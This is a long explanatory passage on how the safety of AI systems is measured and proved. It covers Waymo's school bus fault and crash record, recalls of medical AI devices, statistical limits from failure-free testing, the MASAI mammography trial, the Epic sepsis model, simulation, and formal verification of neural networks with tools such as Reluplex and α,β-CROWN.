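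Waymo traced the first known case of its school bus fault to 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, while looking into a rise in such incidents. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix that stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. NHTSA estimated in October that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered more than 12 million miles in the 44 days between the first known case and the first repaired cars. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions due to the fault, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It told reporters that it believed the fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

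*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, complained on 20 November of five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November announcing the update. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. A delay in receiving the update can't explain these later violations.

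The January case had a different cause, at least in part, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Changing the software's priorities could not have prevented that, although a car that recognised the signals reliably wouldn't have needed to send the query.

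The August release may not explain all the earlier cases either. Atlanta schools have counted nine violations since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026), and any before the release must have had another cause. As with the missed vessels, several causes can produce the same wrong answer, and removing one leaves the others in place.

People also pass school buses: five other vehicles passed the bus in the January case, and Austin issued more than 7,000 violations in all. But the city's school police found that about 98% of those cited in one semester weren't cited again. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in that it counts the whole fleet as one offender. Still, a driver can learn from a fine, while all the cars in a fleet will keep making the same mistake until someone changes the software.

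Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, so in 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though schools close for the summer during part of that period.

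In two later recalls, Waymo limited where its cars could drive before it had a fix. According to NHTSA, the company found that the cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy. According to NHTSA's records, it also restricted freeway driving after problems at construction zones, and began lifting that restriction on 25 June 2026, nine days after it started installing new software. Narrowing the operational design domain works immediately and doesn't require anyone to have found the cause, but it doesn't remove the fault. The Austin district had asked for the same kind of measure when it wanted the cars off the road during school hours.

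### Updates to radiology devices

Medical devices change after approval as well. A 2026 study by Li, Guo and colleagues, cited in *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), found that 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had had software-version updates. An update may retrain the network or only correct a menu, so the figure doesn't show how often the diagnoses changed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a study of kidney-injury prediction in which performance drifted over time and updating the model could improve it. The FDA now lets manufacturers specify some changes in advance and make them without a new submission, as *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* explains.

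Recalls mostly reveal faults in the software around the network. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 113 recalls of 40 devices. Software problems, such as scans being lost or sent to several patients, accounted for 85. An engineer can trace faults like those to a line of code. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and found only ten recalled devices with reported concerns about a wrong or unexpected output. The low number could mean that networks seldom fail or that hospitals seldom notice when they do, since a missed lesion is much harder to notice than a lost scan.

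In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls by cause. Software design was the most common, with 68 recalls, while a change to the software was the recorded cause of only seven. In another 37, or 23%, the manufacturer was still investigating, compared with 9% for all devices cleared by the same route. Faults in AI devices may be harder to locate, but these devices are also newer, so more of their recalls may have been recent.

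This last number may be too low, because a regression appears in the records only if somebody connects the failure with the update. Waymo could make that connection because it owns every car and knows which software each one was running. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that radiology records contain only incomplete links between software versions and later incidents, so someone investigating a missed tumour may not be able to tell which version of the network read the scan.

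## How much evidence test miles and patients give

After engineers find and repair faults in a system, they still don't know how often the remaining ones will hurt somebody. The simplest way to find out is to run the system many times and count the failures. Even if there are none, the true failure rate could be higher than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and one trial has no effect on the next. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A larger p makes a clean record less likely. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

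(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could be zero, but it could also be 0.3%.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to cars, counting each mile as a trial. Crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, their maker would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper limit on the death rate would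 then be 4.74/n instead of 3/n.

Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer car would need even longer because deaths would be rarer. Ghalan and colleagues cite a similar figure for interstate driving, where there is one fatal accident per 662 million km and showing an improvement would take some 6.62 billion km of testing. Injury rates take much less driving to assess. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without one would be enough to show that a car matches human drivers.

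Only test patients who have a disease count as evidence of how often a diagnostic network misses it. If the network catches all 20 patients with a rare form of a disease, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 14% on its miss rate for that form. In the earlier example of seven eyes with new vessels, the limit is 35% even if the network catches all seven. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 patients without a miss. If one person in a thousand has the condition, finding that many patients requires photographing about 300,000 people.

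### What the bound assumes

In a mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist, on the limits of RAND's argument. Strigini accepts its conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. But he points out that the argument assumes the system doesn't change and people keep using it in the same way.

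The trials also have to be independent. Most patients in Gulshan's test set contributed two photographs, and a network that misses disease in one eye may well miss it in the other. If 20 photographs come from ten patients whose two eyes always give the same result, they count as only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 14%. Similarly, a car's thousandth trip past the same junction is much weaker evidence than its first trip past a new one.

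Software updates violate the assumption that the system stays the same. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page. The total grew by about 17 million miles a month. If the company released new software every month and counted only the miles on the current version, a month without a death would give an upper limit of 18 deaths per 100 million miles, 16 times the national rate. Counting the miles from all versions gives a far lower limit but requires assuming that no update made the car more dangerous. Most updates probably change little of the car's behaviour, but one release made Waymo's cars drive past school buses.

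Finally, the test conditions have to resemble the conditions of use. A car's clean record in Phoenix is no evidence that it can drive safely in snow. A trained person also usually sits at the wheel during test drives. When that person takes over, engineers have to decide afterwards whether the car would have crashed, so the count of failures depends partly on their judgment.

### Waymo's crash record

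Waymo publishes its mileage, while other companies with driverless cars publish very little or nothing about theirs. Its comparison with human drivers covers ordinary streets in five urban areas. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo gives for the 271.3 million miles.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
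| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo's crash figures come from reports that NHTSA requires of every company with such cars, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. For the first row, Waymo raised the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

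This is a company's analysis of its own product, although researchers can download the data and peer-reviewed journals have published earlier versions of the method. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

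The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. The IIHS team used the whole urban area and didn't correct for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo's figure gives more weight to the busier districts where its cars drive. The IIHS team also left out Waymo crashes that were too minor to report. Both comparisons still find a much lower rate of injury crashes for Waymo, and the agreement between two quite different methods is better evidence than either percentage.

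Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes in the IIHS sample were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Empty cars can't account for most of the drop in injuries in Waymo's own figures, because its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did. The evidence on cyclists is less clear. Waymo counts nine crashes with injured cyclists and would expect 65 from human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but with so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

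Waymo's crash results may not carry over to new cities or other companies, and a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a system safe. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Careful drivers might compare much better with Waymo, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

The evidence on deaths is still limited. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would include 1.1 fatal crashes on average. The company reported none for that period, but average human drivers would have a 33% chance of having none over the same distance. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six. A car with half the human rate would have about three on average, but average human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15%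 of the time. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical comparison of deaths and doesn't report them separately. It includes any deaths in the last row of the table, so the lack of a separate figure doesn't mean that nobody died.

The 271.3 million miles also combine many software versions. Waymo argues that the results mostly reflect recent versions, since most of the driving is recent. The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed over the years. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a reduction of 80% at 7.1 million miles. This suggests that updates haven't made the cars worse on average. But the school bus fault arose during the same period, and Waymo knew of no collision it had caused, so it didn't show up in the crash figures.

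### Trials with patients

The earlier figures for IDx-DR, the autonomous retinopathy system, came from a well-designed trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes, and primary-care staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures. Experts at a separate reading centre graded the eyes using more detailed images than the system received. The team set its goals in advance, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and the system exceeded both.

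Of the 819 people whose results the team could analyse, 198 had the disease. The measured sensitivity was 87.2%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. At the lower end, the system would miss almost one patient in five. If one form of the disease made up a tenth of the cases, only about 20 patients would have it, as in the example with the 14% limit.

A trial of that kind measures how often the system is right, whereas MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, measured what happened to women when a screening programme used AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned women to this usual double reading or to an AI group, in which software scored each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*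 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88. The trial was designed to show that AI was not worse by more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI narrowly met that test. The trial was too small to show that AI was better, as the researchers acknowledged (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

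Sensitivity was higher with AI, 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do with AI, and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI had found the extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%, so most of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so the number of interval cancers is the better measure of safety.

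*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, which the organisers used to check that the women were safe before the final results were in. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Chance could still have explained the difference in detection, but there was no sign that AI was finding fewer cancers. Interval cancers take two years to appear, so no early analysis could have compared their rates.

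MASAI tested version 1.7 of the Transpara software. Version 2.1 has been available to clinics since December 2024, more than a year before the final results. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran both versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, 2026). The software scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk.

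| Cancers | Score 10 in version 1.7 | Score 10 in version 2.1 | Gained a 10 | Lost a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The newer version is better overall, with an AUC of 0.928 against 0.908. But 11 of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening lost their top score, and for three of those, both radiologists had been at least moderately suspicious. The two versions gave the top score to almost the same number of interval cancers, but 47 of the 200 gained or lost it. A hospital that reads the MASAI results and installs version 2.1 has good reason to expect similar or better performance on average, but it can't assume that the software will catch the same women's cancers. The comparison also used old mammograms, so it can't show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

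### The sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals were using a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. The program used a simple statistical model, not a neural network, but the problem of evidence is the same for both. Its maker, Epic, which supplies electronic patient records, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

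Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about seven out of eight alerts were false. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

The problem was what Epic had counted as success, and at which hospitals, rather than the sample size. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters, so the rule of three would have given it a very tight limit. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues retested the same model at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The AUC was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole stay and 0.62 when they used only those from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Predictions made before doctors had ordered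 a blood culture were about as good as guessing. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors were already worried, much as the kidney networks could learn from the hour of a blood test.

In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, Epic revised the model to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. That advice is sensible, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model, to which neither Michigan's bad result nor a good result from another hospital would apply.

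### Minor crashes as evidence about deaths

Because deaths are rare, researchers can instead count injuries, airbag deployments and insurance claims, which all reach useful numbers within a few million or tens of millions of miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for the overall driving population, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety features, they were 86% and 90% lower. Insurers have their own reasons to record claims accurately, so the study is a useful check on the crash reports, although Waymo worked on it with the insurer.

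Estimating deaths from these events requires assuming that the ratio of severe to minor crashes is roughly the same as for human drivers. Waymo's figures suggest that it isn't. By the counts in the table above, about one human injury crash in 18 is serious or fatal, compared with one in 61 for Waymo. Waymo had only three serious crashes, so its true figure could be anywhere from one in 21 to one in 300. Still, a prediction of serious injuries based on all injuries would have been a reduction of 82%, when the actual reduction was 95%.

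In this case the estimate from common events was too cautious, but such estimates could also be too optimistic. Injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, so the mix of crashes is changing, and a new system may fail in rare and violent ways of its own. Counting minor crashes would not have predicted the 2023 accident in which a robotaxi from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

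### Simulated miles

A simulator can make dangerous situations happen more often than they do on the road. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and the system under test crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then one per million encounters, so it would take 50 million encounters to see 50 crashes. If the simulator makes half of all encounters sharp cut-ins, 10,000 encounters produce about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes.

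The simulator made cut-ins 5,000 times as common as they really are, so each crash gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate is 50 × (1/5,000) / 10,000, which is one per million, as before, but from a 5,000th of the driving. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Real traffic is harder because a dangerous situation builds up over many small movements by several cars. Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They used recordings of ordinary driving to train simulated vehicles that behave normally most of the time but make a dangerous move at critical moments. To make the training manageable, they removed the long uneventful stretches from the data. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among these simulated vehicles and estimated the car's crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than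 ordinary driving would have allowed.

The speed-up relies on the probabilities being right. If sharp cut-ins actually occur three times in 10,000 encounters, the crash rate in the example is three times the estimate, and further simulation would not reveal the mistake. The simulated traffic will also lack any kind of event missing from the recorded driving, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

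Simulated images must also affect the network as real ones do. Ghalan and colleagues used a physical formula to add fog to their images. This fog matched their simulator's fog fairly well by a standard measure (R² = 0.848), yet the steering network reacted to it much more strongly. An image that looks right to a person can therefore still be a poor test of the network. The simulator's fog isn't real either, so even matching reactions would not have shown that the network responds to the formula's fog as it would to real fog.

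Waymo's researchers also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes caused by human mistakes, but the method can't find a crash that only the software would cause, because it only reconstructs crashes that human drivers had.

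Simulation is probably most useful for testing updates. Before release, a company can run every new version through the same million encounters as the old one and compare the results, which it can't do with cars on the road. An error in the simulated traffic would affect both versions, often by a similar amount.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Engineers who release a new version of driving software already know how the last version performed, what they changed and how the new one did in simulation. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the evidence from test miles.

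Suppose the old version was involved in 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The engineers think there is a 90% chance that the new one is just as good, and a 10% chance that it has a fault that raises the rate to 5. The new version then drives 10 million miles without a death. The probability of this is e^−0.05 = 0.95 for a good version and e^−0.5 = 0.61 for a faulty one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault is now

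(0.10 × 0.61) / (0.10 × 0.61 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

After 100 million miles without a death, it would be about 0.1%.

A well-founded starting belief can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed. For the first 10 million miles, though, the result depends mostly on that belief. A sceptic who began at 50% would still be at 39%. The mileage would do almost nothing to settle a disagreement between the sceptic and someone more confident, so they would have to argue about the simulations and the engineering instead. The calculation also considers only two possibilities. If the update could also have introduced a fault that raises the rate to 1, even 100 million clean miles would hardly distinguish that version from a good one.

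Strigini and others have worked on a more cautious method. Engineers state only part of their belief, for example that they are 90% sure the failure rate is below some target, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits this statement. This prevents people from gaining confidence just by choosing convenient mathematics, but someone still has to justify the 90%.

### Evidence from use

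Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. Kalra and Paddock describe a comparison with human drivers in which those miles were too few to support any conclusion about injuries. The figures that now show a large reduction in injuries come from 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel on public streets, among people who had not volunteered for a test. If the cars had been dangerous, the evidence would have been the injuries they caused over those miles.

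Diagnostic networks can be tested more before use than steering networks, because researchers can run them on stored images without affecting anyone's care. Even so, routine use soon reaches more patients than a trial does. About 250,000 women attend Norway's breast screening each year, more than twice as many as in the MASAI trial. One year of AI-supported screening there could reveal differences in interval cancers that the trial was too small to detect, although without random assignment it would be harder to tell whether AI caused them.

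Using a system produces such evidence only if someone counts both its failures and the times it could have failed. Hospitals often count both poorly. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 16% of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning described actual harm. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm per patient from this, because the reports don't show how many patients the devices examined. A health system that does keep track can notice a decline in performance. For example, one model that the US Department of Veterans Affairs used nationwide gave false alarms more often over the years, and a smaller share of its warnings proved correct.

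American rules require companies to report car crashes but not mileage, so the IIHS team could calculate rates only for Waymo. The team had to sort 977 incidents by hand to find the comparable ones, and it doesn't think anyone can keep doing that as fleets grow.

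## How a proof about a network is made

Road tests and patient trials can reveal failures only on the inputs that occur in them. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a specified set, including inputs nobody has tested. Programmers have verified ordinary software this way, including a compiler and the core of an operating system. Neural networks suit this method in one respect, because their output is computed from the input and weights by multiplication, addition and simple fixed functions such as the ReLU. A program can therefore analyze the whole calculation, even though the weights are hard to interpret.

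### Queries and their answers

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the output must have. A verifier then proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample (an input from the set whose output lacks the property), or stops without deciding.

Suppose PilotNet outputs 0.02 for one recorded frame of a right-hand bend. In a query, an engineer might require an output between 0.018 and 0.022 for every picture that differs from this frame by at most one brightness level in each of its 39,600 numbers. There are 3^39,600 such pictures, a number with nearly 19,000 digits, so nobody could test them all.

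For networks that sort images into classes, the usual query is local robustness. Take an image x with the correct label c, and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if

the highest-scoring class for x′ is c, for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every pixel value i

An x′ that breaks this rule is an adversarial example. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a related case in which turning one pixel green in a dashboard picture of a red traffic light makes a network classify the light as green.

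Local robustness partly avoids the problem of the missing specification. A developer can require that a picture labelled "pedestrian" keeps its label when the brightness changes slightly, without having to define "pedestrian" in pixels. But each proof covers only one image and slight variations of it. If a hospital proves local robustness for 100 retinal photographs, those proofs don't cover the next patient's photograph.

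### Two ReLUs worked by hand

Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The input x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the requirement is y ≤ 1.5.

The simplest way to look for a proof is interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of each step from that of the previous one. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the attempt fails.

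The requirement does hold, though, because y is x without its sign and never exceeds 1. The bound of 2 is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent, when both depend on the same x. For y to reach 2, both ReLUs would have to output 1 together, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y lies between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y again lies between 0 and 1. The requirement holds on both halves, which together cover the whole range, so the proof is complete. This method, called branch and bound, calculates a bound and, if it is too loose, splits the problem and tries again on the parts.

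A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Interval arithmetic is sound because its ranges can be too wide but never too narrow. A method is complete if it can prove or disprove every property, given enough time. Interval arithmetic without splitting is incomplete, as the example shows. Splitting on ReLUs can make a method complete, because once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is an ordinary weighted sum, and a computer can find its maximum exactly.

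If the requirement had been y ≤ 0.9, splitting could not have proved it, because the network violates it at x = 1. Running the network on that input shows the violation immediately. Verifiers therefore usually search for counterexamples as well as proofs.

Splitting can produce an enormous number of cases. A ReLU is undecided if its input is positive for some points in the set and negative for others. Each undecided ReLU can be on or off, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ cases. Two ReLUs give up to four, although only two matter in the example because the ReLUs are never both on. Thirty can give more than a billion. In practice, most ReLUs are decided when the input set is small, so verifiers can handle networks with many thousands of them. Queries get harder as ε grows because more ReLUs become undecided.

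### Reluplex and the worst case

Reluplex (2017), an influential early verifier, puts off splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities, and allows trial solutions to break the ReLU rule temporarily.

In the example, call the outputs of the two ReLUs a and b. Reluplex looks for a counterexample, meaning values with a + b > 1.5. It might start with x = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.6. That breaks the rule for b, since ReLU(−1) is 0. Setting b to 0 brings the sum down to 1, and raising a to 1.6 to make up for it breaks the rule for a. When such repairs keep failing, the program splits on one of the ReLUs:

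- If b's ReLU is off, then b = 0 and x is at least 0, so the sum is x, which is at most 1.
- If b's ReLU is on, then x is at most 0, so a = 0 and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case allows a sum above 1.5, so there is no counterexample and the property holds.

The Reluplex paper also proves that queries about ReLU networks are NP-complete. They therefore belong to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For example, the condition "p or q or not r", where each letter is 1 for true or 0 for false, fails only when p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1. ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 in that case and 0 in all others. A network can add up one such ReLU for each condition in a puzzle (with some extra ReLUs to rule out values between 0 and 1). Its output can then reach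 0 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast could solve every such puzzle quickly.

That result concerns the worst case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between verifiers that included 100 puzzles of this kind with up to 100 letters. Three of the seven verifiers solved all of them.

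### Bounds made of straight lines

Much of the progress since Reluplex has come from tighter bounds, which leave fewer cases to split. A widely used method, CROWN, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1, because the x's cancel. This proves the requirement without any splitting, since the lines keep the connection to x that interval arithmetic loses.

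The lines don't always give the exact answer. One output in a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang comes to

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3 ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. The lines give y ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is at most 7. The true maximum is 6, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Splitting on the first ReLU brings the limit down to exactly 6, but splitting on the second leaves it at 7. In a large network, picking the right ReLUs to split can therefore save a lot of work, and researchers have developed several rules of thumb for it.

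Tighter bounds proved more than intervals in a test on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, compared their own verifier with a commercial one from MathWorks on 40 ACAS Xu queries. The commercial tool's interval bounds proved none of them. NNV3's approximate method, which is incomplete, proved 19, taking less than a second per query on average. Its exact method, which is complete, proved only 17 because it hit the 15-minute time limit on another 17.

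### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest has run every year since 2020, most recently in Lisbon. The 2025 contest had 25 benchmarks, each a set of related queries with individual time limits. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned none for an undecided query, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing would therefore raise a tool's score on average only if more than about 94% of its guesses were right.

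The winner was α,β-CROWN, which has come first every year since 2021. It combines CROWN's lines with branch and bound, adjusts α to tighten the lines, and runs on graphics processors. It scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 on the 16 main benchmarks, and the runner-up, NeuralSAT, scored 1,430.2. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Task of the networks | Weights | Numbers in the input | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
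|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small photographs, transformer networks | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
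| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Progress on verifying ACAS Xu has been fast. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every query about the largest network in the table, partly because some of those queries let only one pixel change. It left more than a third of the queries about the tiny transformers undecided, because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the three small-photograph benchmarks, had removed queries that a basic method could already prove, so a developer checking an ordinary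 set of images might be able to prove a larger share of queries.

The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for driving. The verifier proved none of the 45 queries and found counterexamples for 43. Nine queries allowed only the smallest disturbance (presumably one brightness level out of 255), so at least seven of those nine had counterexamples. To save memory and energy, these networks use mostly or only weights of +1 and −1, which may make them less robust than ordinary networks. But a car could well use such a network to read signs, because car computers are small.

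A sound method can still give wrong answers if the software has a bug. One benchmark consisted of 50 queries with hidden counterexamples, so any "proof" was wrong. NeuralSAT returned 12 such false proofs and another verifier, CORA, returned 18. Only α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the benchmark. On the photographs with 100 classes, the older version of NNV that entered the contest returned "proved" for 190 of 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. If those counterexamples are valid, at least 19 of NNV's results must be wrong. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

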